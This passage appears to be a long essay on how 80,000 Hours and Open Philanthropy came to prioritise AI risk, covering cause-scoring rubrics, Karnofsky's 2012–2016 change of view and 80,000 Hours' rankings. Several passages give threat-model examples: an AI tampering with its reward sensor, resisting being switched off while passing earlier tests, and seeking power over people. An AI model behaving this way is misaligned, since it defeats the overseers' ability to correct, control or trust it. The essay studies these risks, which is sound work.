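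The real scores were close to those in the first example. In 80,000 Hours' 2017 profile of AI risk, Wiblin gave it 15 for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, a total of 27. Scale got 15 because the profile estimated a 1% to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe within a century, a range with a logarithmic midpoint of about 3%. Fewer than 100 people worked directly on the problem, and spending for the year was expected to be about $9 million. Companies and others were spending over 100 times as much on making AI more powerful.

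According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours' 2016 analysis rated AI risk, its top area, over a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, its lowest. A factor of a thousand equals six points on the scoring scale, so if the gap was similar in 2017, global health would have scored no more than about 21. Neglectedness alone could account for a gap of that size, since spending of $300 billion a year scores 0 on neglectedness, eight points below AI.

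Factory farming ranked below AI risk mainly because of scale. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader posting as OmariZi asked why it ranked lower when the short descriptions of the two problems looked so similar. 80,000 Hours replied that the two were about equally neglected and solvable, but that solving AI risk would do 100 to 1,000 times as much good, a lead of four to six points. It put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe at about 10%, and estimated that ending factory farming would raise the expected value of the future by 0.01% to 0.1%.

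### Where the far future comes in

That last comparison measures the suffering of farmed animals by how ending it would affect the future, and a different measure could change the result. 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* estimates that the slaughter of farmed animals each year is equivalent to between 60 million and 800 billion humans going through the same experience. The top of that range is more than 13,000 times the bottom, a difference of over eight points on the scale. But 80,000 Hours also guesses that work on factory farming has no substantial effect on the very long-term future, so someone scoring mainly by long-term effects can ignore most of that uncertainty.

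To compare AI with global health, 80,000 Hours uses a rubric that scores cuts in extinction risk and years of healthy life saved on the same scale. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1% scores 14, the same as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. A 10% cut scores 16, which at the same rate would equal ten billion healthy years annually, but the rubric leaves the healthy-life entry for that score blank. The eight billion people now alive live a combined eight billion years each year, so no improvement in their health could score 16.

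How would AI score if only people alive today counted? The following rough estimate is the author's own and not 80,000 Hours'. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost each of eight billion people 40 years of healthy life. Removing a 10% risk of it would then save

8 billion × 40 × 0.1 = 32 billion years,

or 320 million a year when spread over a century. This is about halfway between the rubric's entries for 12 and 14, so scale would score 13 instead of 16. Even 13 is a little generous, because if the catastrophe could come at any time in the next hundred years, many people alive today would already have died of something else. Allowing for that cuts the average loss to around ten years and the score to about 12.

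Counting the far future therefore adds three or four points to AI's scale score, a factor of roughly 30 to 100. This is far less than Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives would have added. His figure would have raised the score by another ten points or so, and no other cause could have matched existential risk. On the same assumptions, Karnofsky's suggestion that extinction is about five times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive would give a scale score between 14 and 15. 80,000 Hours chose a rate between Karnofsky's and Bostrom's, called such trade-offs extremely uncertain, and admitted that it had not fully explained its reasoning.

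If future people are not counted, AI risk's total in the worked example falls from 28 to 24 or 25. That is still higher than global health's 21, because so few people were working on AI.

### Counting neglect twice

80,000 Hours introduced the quantified version partly to prevent double counting. When people score causes informally, they can credit a problem three times for being neglected, because it also remains large when nobody has dealt with it and looks easy when nobody has taken the obvious first steps. The quantified version separates these effects by asking what doubling the number of people working on a problem would achieve. Doubling a field of ten takes only ten more people, while doubling a field of 10,000 takes another 10,000, so a tiny field does not look easy merely because each newcomer makes a big difference.

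A scorer can still count the same reason towards both neglectedness and solvability. Wiblin expected rapid early progress in AI safety because the easiest and most useful discoveries had not yet been made. That is a good reason for a high neglectedness score, but using it to raise solvability as well would count it twice. Wiblin probably didn't do this, since he scored solvability at only 4 out of 8.

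A forum essay, *Against neglectedness*, argues that if the framework's middle terms cancel, they add no information, and one could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros. But people can look up how much a field spends, and that may help them estimate something they cannot look up. The ratios are worth using only when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Trials give a fairly direct figure for the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets, so the parts are not easier to estimate there, but no comparable figure exists for AI.

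The essay also notes that the formula fails for a problem nobody works on, because doubling zero resources still gives zero. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming at least $1 million a year goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

### Where one problem ends and another begins

80,000 Hours concedes that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an unusually good part of global health to work on. Someone who wanted to could therefore raise or lower a problem's score by changing how it is defined.

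Dividing a problem into smaller parts does not change the total score if the scorer is consistent. Suppose someone divides malaria into 1,000 identical districts. Each district has a thousandth of the disease and a thousandth of the spending, so its scale score falls by six points, its neglectedness score rises by six and the total stays the same. The scores become unreliable when the scorer draws the problem's boundary differently for different factors.

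The framework can overstate the case for working on AI risk if its scores for importance and neglectedness cover different problems. A 10% risk may include machines that escape human control, terrorists who use AI to build weapons and dictators who use it to stay in power. If the neglectedness score counts only the technical researchers who study the first of these, the framework includes the full danger but only part of the effort against it. Companies also contribute indirectly, because they have commercial reasons to make their products do what customers ask. 80,000 Hours leaves such indirect work out of neglectedness because it is hard to measure, and allows for it by lowering solvability. That is consistent, but the effect of the indirect work must then be estimated as part of solvability, the factor that people know least about.

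### A guess of 1%

There is no established figure for how much of the risk from AI a doubling of effort would remove. In 2017, when the field had about $10 million a year, 80,000 Hours guessed around 1%. When it answered OmariZi, funding was about $100 million a year and its guess was still around 1%. On this estimate, removing a tenth of the risk would take ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase from $10 million to about $10 billion a year.

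If the true figure in 2017 had been 0.01%, AI's total would have been 23, only two points above global health. The evidence available at the time probably could not have ruled that out. The size of the risk was nearly as uncertain. The later profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* put it at about 10%, but noted that some experts put it as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%. Raising the estimate from 0.5% to 50% adds four points to AI's total.

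A more basic weakness is that the scores can't represent extra work that does net harm, because they are logarithms, which are defined only for positive amounts. Wiblin warned that it was easy to do more harm than good in AI policy, for instance by telling governments that AI would give them an advantage over their rivals and so encouraging an arms race. In 2014, 80,000 Hours had a similar worry about synthetic biology, where research into the risks might help someone find a dangerous application. A scorer can subtract the expected harm before taking the logarithm, but this works only if the result is still positive.

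80,000 Hours never treated the total scores as precise. It was reasonably confident in differences of four points or more, and considered three or fewer a close call. It also doubted that any problem was 10,000 times as pressing as another, even when the scores implied it. It later dropped the scores because they looked more precise than they were, as its website director explained in a reply to *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*.

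According to *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) also gives tractability somewhat less weight now than in its early years, because a cause that looks hopeless in its second year may be making progress by its fifth. Its example is the campaign to build more housing in American cities, which it backed early and which has since won major reforms in New York and California. One success that a funder picks from its own record is weak evidence, but it shows that an early tractability score can be badly misleading.

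### Does neglect predict impact?

In the worked example, each newcomer to a field with 100 times as many people had a hundredth of the effect. This holds if every doubling of the number of people solves the same share of the problem, which 80,000 Hours considers the most likely pattern. People tend to do the most useful work first, so less of it is left for later recruits.

Suppose instead that everyone contributes equally until the problem is solved. If going from 100 people to 200 solves 1% of the problem, going from 1,000 to 2,000 solves 10%. Neglectedness falls from 8 to 6, but solvability rises from 4 to 6, so the total does not change. A jobseeker then cannot use neglectedness to judge where they would do more good. The framework can handle this case if the scorer reassesses solvability as the field grows.

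*Against neglectedness* argues that making AI safe may be a problem of this kind, because partial progress could be worth almost nothing until someone completes the solution. The last researcher would then matter as much as the first. But nobody knows how much work a solution requires. If it is equally likely to need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 people, each doubling of the field is about equally likely to solve the problem, so each extra person adds less value as the field grows. 80,000 Hours' assumption is therefore reasonable for AI as long as people know this little about how hard the problem is.

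The essay's more practical objection is that people don't actually do the most useful work first. By the essay's count, only four of the 76 British animal charities on one list seemed to focus on factory farming. A crowded field can therefore contain excellent opportunities that nobody has taken. Mosquito nets are an example, in a field with annual spending of $300 billion.

Neglect sometimes leads donors to good opportunities. Coefficient Giving reports that lead poisoning causes over 1.5 million deaths a year but attracted only $10–15 million in annual philanthropy before it launched a dedicated fund in 2024. Diseases with a similar toll received a hundred times as much. Progress had already proved possible in Bangladesh, where lead levels in people's blood fell by about 30% after a study found lead in turmeric and the authorities acted. But the case for the fund rests on evidence like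 this that the problem can be reduced, as well as on the small budgets.

Neglect is a reason to work on a problem only if other people are ignoring it for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours thinks that society badly undervalues future generations, so anyone who values them more should expect to find unusually good opportunities. That reasoning supports work on AI for readers who already share those values, but less so for those who think most people give the far future about the right weight.

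In brief replies to the essay, 80,000 Hours said it already gives up to four points for personal fit, which would close most of the gap between AI and global health for someone exceptionally suited to global health and unable to work on AI. It also accepted that some of these complications narrow the gap between AI and climate change, but did not think they reversed the ranking.

Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute drew a different ranking from the same table. In *Best problems to work on?*, he puts AI third among existential risks for humanity, after nuclear war and biotechnology, but says that it may come first for groups like his own that can do something about its neglect. These judgements are compatible because the scores measure what one more person would add, so a problem can deserve a small group's full attention without deserving most of the world's.

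### A more crowded field

AI safety is a much larger field than when 80,000 Hours scored it. Spending rose from $3 million in 2015 to about $9 million in 2017 and around $50 million in 2020, and was about $100 million a year according to the reply to OmariZi. The score for 2025 and 2026 depends on the field's current size and on whose work counts as part of it. In the rubric, $100 million a year is equivalent to 1,000 people, and $1 billion to 10,000.

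The table applies the rubric to fields of both sizes, assuming a 10% risk and that doubling the field still removes 1% of that risk. The last column uses the rough estimate for people alive today.

| Case | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total | Total if only people now alive count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 100 people | 16 | 8 | 4 | 28 | 24–25 |
| 80,000 Hours' 2017 profile | 15 | 8 | 4 | 27 | 23–24 |
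| $100 million a year, 1,000 people | 16 | 6 | 4 | 26 | 22–23 |
| $1 billion a year, 10,000 people | 16 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 20–21 |

With spending of $100 million a year, the total score is only one point below the 2017 figure, because the estimated risk has risen. Counting only people can make the field look more neglected than it is, since the rubric assumes $100,000 a year per person. If 1,000 people cost $300,000 each, spending would be $300 million a year and neglectedness would score 5.

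If global health still scores about 21, AI leads by five points if the field spends $100 million a year and by three if it spends $1 billion, which 80,000 Hours would call close. If only people alive today count, the lead shrinks to a point or two at $100 million and disappears at $1 billion, so at the higher figure AI's lead would depend on counting future generations. In 2017 the field was so small that AI led either way. Spending $1 billion a year would also make AI less neglected than factory farming, which has about 3,000 people and $400 million, for a neglectedness score of about 5.

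All this assumes that solvability has not changed. Researchers can now run experiments on far more capable systems than existed in 2017, so doubling the effort may well achieve more than it would have then. To offset the growth from 100 people to 1,000, a doubling would have to remove 10% of the risk instead of 1%.

Coefficient Giving will consider a cause that other funders already support. It now gives importance much more weight than it did a decade ago, and says that a donor who knows a crowded field well can still find gaps in it.

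## What persuaded Open Philanthropy to fund work on AI risk?

In 2012 hardly anyone was spending money on AI risk. Karnofsky took this neglect as a warning, although the scoring method would have counted it in the cause's favour. He thought that if the danger were real, AI experts would be talking about it, so their silence probably meant they knew of a good objection. By 2016 he had abandoned that reasoning, and Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, had made AI risk a major priority.

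Karnofsky described his reversal in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). Few funders have published anything so detailed about their own mistakes. But it is a recollection, and people tend to remember changing their minds in response to evidence, so what he wrote while his views were changing is a useful check.

### The 2012 critique

Karnofsky first heard the case in 2007 from people around MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He found it fascinating but felt unqualified to judge it. GiveWell's readers kept asking about the institute, and in 2012 he answered them at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He declined to recommend it and suggested that donors would probably help its mission more by withholding their money.

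His main technical objection was about what kind of AI people would build. The institute assumed that a highly capable AI would be an agent, a system that acts in the world to achieve a goal, and it wanted to make sure that the goal was a good one. Karnofsky replied that most software is a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best, and the driver is free to ignore it. He described the two kinds of program like this:

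- A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim, then shows a person the action and the reasons for it.
- An agent makes the same calculation, then carries out the action.

Programmers can usually separate calculating from acting, so he thought they could build an extremely capable AI without letting it act. Such a tool might help them work out how to make a safe agent. He put the chance of disaster from an all-powerful agent above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that its goal was safe. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He therefore feared that the institute's work, if it had any effect on the risk of extinction, would increase it.

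Yudkowsky had already argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it didn't explain why ordinary software works without goals.

He also doubted the institute itself. It had no impressive endorsements from relevant experts, and he had found no public statement from its best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, agreeing with its specific views. In 2009 it had lost about $119,000 to theft, more than a fifth of its budget for the year. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, generally accepted the complaints about the institute's past competence.

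Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even if the institute had only a tiny chance of being right. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging and noted that the institute's leaders rejected it too. He rejected it again in the January 2014 debate.

But he considered reducing global catastrophic risks fairly promising, and advised donors who cared about extinction to set money aside for organisations they might want to support later.

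### What the experts' silence meant

GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, and Karnofsky began to meet more people who worked on machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data. They told him that most of their colleagues either had no interest in MIRI's concerns or were afraid of looking unserious by discussing them. Few seemed to have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger.

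In January 2014 Karnofsky's team started a "shallow investigation", a brief study to help decide whether a cause deserves a longer one. According to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the staff first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments about AI risk. Between February and April they interviewed three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. By June, Karnofsky's best guess was that useful work was not being done, and that experts had no good reason to ignore it.

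The most dramatic change came after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* later that year. Bostrom argued that an AI much more intelligent than people might pursue a badly chosen goal so effectively that it destroyed humanity. Karnofsky had skimmed the book in advance, thought its message very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, several public figures praised it. Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving an AI goals that match human values. Friends in the field reported that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. Karnofsky found the critics' objections unconvincing. He had guessed that his own distinction between tools and agents was the experts' unspoken objection, but he saw no AI researcher use anything like it.

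Some invented numbers show how much such a reaction could matter. Suppose that someone starts out 80% sure that experts have a good objection. Suppose also that, if they do, there is a 75% chance that a famous book will provoke one of them to publish it. If no good objection appears, the probability that one exists falls to

(0.8 × 0.25) ÷ (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1) = 50%.

The weak point in the argument is Karnofsky's own judgement that no good objection had appeared. A reader who found the critics convincing would have had no reason to change their mind.

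The team then paused its investigation to wait for a conference on the subject. The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, held it in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Open Philanthropy sent two people and called the event "a major update". Many prominent AI researchers signed an open letter afterwards, though Karnofsky thought the letter was too broad to count as endorsing Bostrom's arguments.

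His team saw grounds for concern however it interpreted the signatures. If the signatories wanted research on how people might lose control of AI, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the danger were not examining it. The team could still have reached the opposite conclusion if the experts had explained why the danger was not real, so its reasoning is sound provided that the staff would have listened to such an explanation.

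Karnofsky was also learning about deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Both weakened his case for tools. A system trained in these ways may go straight from what it observes to what it does, leaving no list of scored options for a person to inspect. He now saw that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that it might be extremely hard to see how an AI reached its answers. The first worry has proved right, as companies now sell agents that browse the web, write software and send emails for their users.

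He concluded that no academic field had real expertise in AI risk. The subject mixes technical and social questions that no branch of computer science needs to answer in its ordinary work, so even a brilliant researcher might never have thought about them. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. Silence from experts was therefore much weaker evidence than he had assumed. But if nobody counts as an expert, it is also harder to find out that a small group of enthusiasts is wrong.

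### The case for AI in 2016

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* records that Open Philanthropy made AI a priority within its work on global catastrophic risks in March 2015. By then Elon Musk had promised $10 million for research in the area. Karnofsky worried that other donors had been persuaded for the same reasons he had, and that the cause was no longer neglected. After spending a year looking at who was doing what in the field, he concluded that it was still neglected. In May 2016, his *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* called the cause an "outstanding philanthropic opportunity".

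The case depended on what Karnofsky called transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI would probably qualify if it could do, unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. It would probably also qualify if it could do all the work of scientists in developing another technology that changed the world as much. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident of that figure, and highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

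He expected progress in AI to do more good than harm. He worried most about misuse, for instance by dictators or terrorists, and about accidents in which a capable system pursued the wrong goal. He did not think a catastrophic accident very likely, but the stakes were so high that even a modest chance mattered.

His biggest doubt had long been tractability, since work on such a distant technology could easily be futile. A 20-year horizon made it more plausible that current research would still apply. Researchers had also shown him problems they could start on immediately. For example, a system that learns to maximise a reward might discover that it can tamper with the sensor that measures the reward, and then resist being switched off. It could pass every test beforehand, because only a very capable system with access to the real world would find that strategy.

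Little public evidence supported the 10% figure. One survey asked leading AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but Karnofsky thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three friends who were early in their research careers: Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. With three other researchers, they listed the main abilities that AI still lacked, and the list was not obviously long. Karnofsky thought one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough. Deep learning had already cut the best error rate in an image-recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person.

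He admitted that outsiders could not check most of this, and he feared that his friends and the effective altruism community might be an echo chamber. To test his views, he asked to talk with 35 other AI researchers. He spoke to 25 and found fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, but a few prominent people he suspected were sceptical declined to talk.

Karnofsky argued that this was quite different from Pascal's mugging, because the investigation could have led him to a lower number. For example, he gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

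The forecast runs until 2036. In December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and has proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but it does not yet do most of the jobs of 2016 without human help. With almost ten years left, 10% looks very cautious as an estimate, though he offered it as a minimum. Anyone who put the chance below 1% looks badly mistaken. His reasoning has also held up, since progress has come mainly from extending a few general methods. But progress in AI cannot show that he was right about the danger, or that grants made in 2016 could reduce it.

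### Betting on hits

A month before he made the case for AI, Karnofsky published a general defence of grants that will probably fail. Open Philanthropy called the approach hits-based giving and compared it to venture capital, where a few huge successes make up for many failures. A grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 early deaths has the same expected value as one certain to prevent 500.

The main evidence for the approach came from history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crops that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving a billion lives. The feminist philanthropist Katharine McCormick funded the early research behind the contraceptive pill. In Klein's *Transcript* (2021) of a *New York Times* interview, Karnofsky doubted that he would have picked out crop yields in Mexico as philanthropy's greatest success. To repeat such successes, a funder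 needs some ability to recognise them in advance, and a list of past successes is poor evidence that anyone has that ability.

The approach also meant giving up several ordinary safeguards. Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion or go to great lengths to avoid intellectual bubbles. Karnofsky shared a house with Beckstead, who by then worked for him, and argued that he would miss some of his best ideas if he excluded friends' advice. Staff were to disclose such ties, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues who had no personal connection. These precautions are sensible, but the funder still decides whether a counterargument is good enough.

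### Why not put everything on the far future?

If Bostrom's numbers were even roughly right, a funder that maximised expected value might give everything to reducing existential risk. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy would not. He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as the belief that the far future matters most or that chickens matter nearly as much as people. Open Philanthropy would put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

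One argument for this is that the best opportunities run out. Karnofsky guessed that, beyond a certain point, giving ten times as much to a cause like AI risk would achieve only twice as much. Suppose that there are ten worldviews, and that the first grants under the best one do five times as much good as those under any other. Splitting the money equally achieves

5 + 9 × 1 = 14,

while putting it all behind the best worldview achieves

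5 × 2 = 10.

The advantage disappears if the best worldview is nine times as good as the others, since both strategies then achieve 18. Bostrom's figures would make the far future much more than nine times as good. Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails when one worldview is orders of magnitude better. He avoided that result by treating the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable in expected value, partly because he distrusted the calculations that made one of them look astronomically better. He said he found this kind of uncertainty hard to model formally.

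His other main argument does not require comparing worldviews on a single scale. He imagines people with different values who have to agree on how to use money before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the fortune should give some of it to everyone's favourite causes, up to the point where returns fall sharply. On Karnofsky's figures, the rich person's own cause would lose half of what it could have achieved, and the others would gain enormously. The rule is attractive, but it leaves open whose values deserve a share.

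Karnofsky also hoped that backing several long shots would help the organisation learn whether its judgement was any good. If it backs ten causes, each with an independent 10% chance of a great success, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Even a funder with excellent judgement would therefore have no successes about a third of the time. Karnofsky did not recommend that small donors diversify, because even $100,000 a year is too little to exhaust the best opportunities in a cause.

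At first the policy moved more staff time than money towards AI. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* forecast at least $10 million in grants for each of criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million in total to work on AI risk by October 2016. The largest grant, $5.5 million, helped Russell start a research centre at Berkeley. This was a large sum for the field, since MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had each been running on about $1 million a year. By 2024, Open Philanthropy listed more than 240 grants in its AI programme.

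### Moral argument or new beliefs about AI?

Karnofsky's moral views seem to have changed much less than his views about AI. He already thought existential risk was a promising cause when he wrote the 2012 critique. In 2014, writing for Open Philanthropy, he saw no obvious flaw in the logic of "Astronomical Waste" but gave it only some weight. Nothing in his account suggests that a new argument about future people later persuaded him. The turning points he describes concern what experts believed and how AI was developing.

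In his 2016 case for funding work on AI risk, Karnofsky mentioned that misuse of AI might do permanent damage to the world, but he never multiplied that harm by the number of people who might live in the far future. He wrote that without the 20-year forecast, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority. New beliefs about AI therefore explain most of the timing and scale of the commitment.

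Moral arguments influenced Open Philanthropy earlier and less directly. The people who told Karnofsky about AI in 2007 also pointed him to Bostrom's essay and presented work on AI as an especially important way to reduce existential risk. Their concern for the far future helps explain why they kept raising AI with a charity evaluator that recommended mosquito nets.

A third change was in how Karnofsky judged arguments in general. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that he had grown more willing to trust simple, logical arguments with strange conclusions, even where nobody could test them by trial and error. One of his examples was the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who reasoned his way to supporting the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts long before most people agreed. Bentham's record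 is impressive, but later generations may remember him partly because they came to share his conclusions. This change would have made Karnofsky more receptive to both Bostrom's ethics and MIRI's warnings, so nobody can cleanly separate their influences.

The influence of Karnofsky's new friendships is just as hard to isolate. He thought they had played a relatively minor part, but much of his evidence about what AI researchers believed came through them.

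Open Philanthropy made concern for the far future an explicit part of its budgeting only after it had committed to AI. In a 2018 update on how it divided money between worldviews, it described a "long-termist" worldview that would judge grants by how much they improved civilisation's long-term prospects, and a "near-termist" one that would not.

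## How did 80,000 Hours come to rank AI risk first?

Open Philanthropy could act on its new view of AI by making grants, but 80,000 Hours had to persuade people, many of them students, to spend their careers on the problem. Its main tool was a published ranking of the world's problems, and AI risk has been at the top since 2016.

### From donating to direct work

The early advice suited global health. As 80,000 Hours explained in 2014, distributing more mosquito nets takes money but relatively few extra skilled people, so earning to give often made sense for a graduate who cared about malaria.

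By 2015 the staff had largely moved on from earning to give. In a post for 80,000 Hours (2015), MacAskill asked himself and three colleagues what share of altruistic graduates open to any career should aim to earn to give in the long term. Their answers ranged from 10% to 20%. He regretted promoting the idea so heavily, because many people now thought 80,000 Hours recommended little else.

Earning to give became less of a priority partly because money had become easier to find. Good Ventures meant to spend billions of dollars over the next 30 to 40 years, and Musk and Open Philanthropy were putting millions into AI safety, which had been an obscure subject two years earlier. These donors needed people to fund. MacAskill added that anyone who put global poverty first and thought highly of cash transfers would probably want more people to earn to give. The move towards other causes therefore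 also contributed to the retreat from earning to give.

### The first rankings

80,000 Hours first wrote about the importance of AI for the far future in 2013, according to a note in its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. In its first ranking, in January 2014, global catastrophic risks (including AI and engineered diseases) came third of eleven causes, behind research on priorities and promoting effective altruism. Factory farming came fifth and global health sixth.

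The third-place ranking depended heavily on the staff's assumptions. 80,000 Hours also worked out which problems would top the list under eight alternative views, and under six of those views catastrophic risks dropped out of the leading places. They dropped out for readers who gave less weight to future generations, expected the future to be bad, or wanted to be fairly certain of doing good.

Around 2015, 80,000 Hours' *The four big challenges* described the causes with the most support among the organisation's readers: extreme poverty, factory farming, catastrophic risks and working out how to do the most good. The staff thought AI might not be the most immediately pressing risk, but that it could be especially dangerous and was among the most neglected. A handful of researchers worked on making AI safe, compared with tens of thousands working on making machines more powerful.

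A year later, 80,000 Hours ranked AI risk first. Effective Altruism Concepts records that it now fully recommended only three areas: AI risk, promoting effective altruism and research on priorities. It recommended the rest "sometimes", and offered a quiz that let readers vary the assumptions. Todd connects the timing with a computer's victory at the board game Go. In 2014 Bostrom had predicted that a computer would need ten years to beat the best human player, but Google DeepMind's program did it in March 2016. The result was weak evidence about the future of civilisation, but it suggested that people who already took AI seriously were underestimating how fast it was advancing.

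### The route as Todd retells it

In his 2026 account, Todd describes a search that led to ever larger and more neglected problems. The table lists his steps and the basis for each.

| Step | Todd's main reason | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| From problems in rich countries to global poverty | The poorest people have about a twentieth of the income of someone on the US poverty line, and the best health programmes do perhaps five times better again | Poverty and neglect |
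| From poverty to factory farming | Farms kill around a trillion animals a year, and the campaign against them has about $400 million a year | The number of animals, and neglect |
| From animals to future generations | There could be a million generations to come, and they cannot vote or buy things | The size of the future, and neglect |
| From future generations to existential risk | Only a permanent disaster would stop later generations from solving their other problems | The size of the future |
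| From climate change to pandemics | An engineered disease could kill far more people, and much less money goes to preventing one | Severity and neglect |
| From pandemics to AI | AI could change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did, and about 1,000 people work on controlling it | Beliefs about AI, and neglect |

The argument relies on the size of the future in its third and fourth steps. The last two steps compare one existential risk with another, so they build on the importance already given to these risks, but they don't strictly need the size of the future. Todd points out that cutting the risk of everyone's death by one percentage point is worth 80 million lives today. Saving that many with mosquito nets, at $5,000 each, would cost $400 billion. Anyone who thinks the risk is large and can be reduced by that much for less money could move from global poverty to AI without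 the third and fourth steps.

The retelling simplifies the history. None of the early lists put animals first, and by January 2014 catastrophic risks already ranked above both factory farming and global health. Todd's argument for moving to animals is also a strong argument for continuing to focus on them. One campaign spent about $85 million over ten years persuading companies to buy cage-free eggs, and has spared around a billion hens from cages, at less than nine cents each. 80,000 Hours ranks factory farming lower mainly because it expects work on the problem to have little effect on the far future.

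Some of the multiplication is also doubtful. Todd estimates that work on the best global health programmes does 100 times as much good as work on a typical American social problem, and that work on AI may do 100 times as much good as the health work. Multiplied together, these estimates put AI work at 10,000 times the good of work on the American problem. On its page of rankings, 80,000 Hours claims only that work on its top problems does 100 to 1,000 times as much good as work on causes such as education in rich countries.

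### Why climate change comes last

80,000 Hours ranks climate change last of nine problems, although it usually tops young people's lists of the world's most important problems. Todd expects 2–3°C of warming, with floods, famines and droughts that hurt the poorest most, but he finds nothing in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to suggest that civilisation would end. He writes that even at 5°C, wheat yields in temperate regions would probably rise by about 18%, though maize yields near the equator would fall by about 24%.

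He treats the economy in the same way. If it grows by 2.5% a year for 75 years, people will be about six times as rich as now. Taking off 30% for climate damage leaves them

6 × 0.7 = 4.2 times as rich.

He also points out that the world spends about $1.6 trillion a year on climate change but probably under $10 billion on preventing the worst pandemics. In a note, 80,000 Hours also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users gave climate change a 2% chance of cutting the world's population by a tenth by 2100, compared with 11% for nuclear war and 14% for a pandemic.

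A critic can answer several of these points. The 30% loss comes from a network of central banks, which projects losses above that level at 3°C of warming. Todd considers 3°C the top of the likely range, and losses would presumably be larger at 5°C or 6°C. His calculation also assumes that warming reduces income without slowing growth. If growth fell from 2.5% to 1.5% a year, people would be only about three times as rich after 75 years. An average is also a poor guide to the losses of a farmer near the equator whose maize has failed. Karnofsky's old worry that warming might start a war worse than the warming itself still applies.

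These answers make climate change look considerably worse than Todd's calculations do, but they don't show that it is likely to end civilisation, and they don't change the gap in spending. His decision to rank climate change below pandemics therefore still holds for someone choosing where one more person would help most, which is a different question from which problem does more harm.

### The 2022 profile

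In August 2022, 80,000 Hours published *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* by Benjamin Hilton, its longest treatment of any problem. The organisation's website director, Arden Koehler, and its chief executive, Howie Lempel, broadly agreed with his conclusions. Hilton concentrated on systems that can make plans and understand their own situation. Following a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, he argued that such a system with the wrong goal might try to gain and keep power over people, because power is useful for almost any goal.

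He estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at about 10%. This was an overall guess based on the estimates of people who study the subject. When a reader asked who could believe the risk was far above 50%, another reader named two AI safety researchers, Nate Soares and Evan Hubinger, who put it at about 80%.

Hilton estimated that around 300 people were working directly on AI risk, about two-thirds of them on technical research. His 90% confidence interval ran from 100 to 1,500. One reader wondered how the number could be so small when AI risk had been at the top of the movement's agenda for most of a decade. Hilton replied that he had counted strictly, leaving out himself and people still in training, and that the field had few senior people to teach newcomers.

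The most probing objection came from a reader, Sjlver, who feared that safety research might make matters worse. For example, tools for understanding AI systems also make companies more confident about releasing them. Koehler answered that people who aim at a goal will make progress towards it on average, even if they sometimes make mistakes. That is reasonable if the mistakes are random, but companies have commercial reasons to adopt the findings that make their products easier to sell, so the mistakes may tend in one direction. Hilton replied, more convincingly, that he had tried to imagine a world with no safety research and it didn't seem safer to him.

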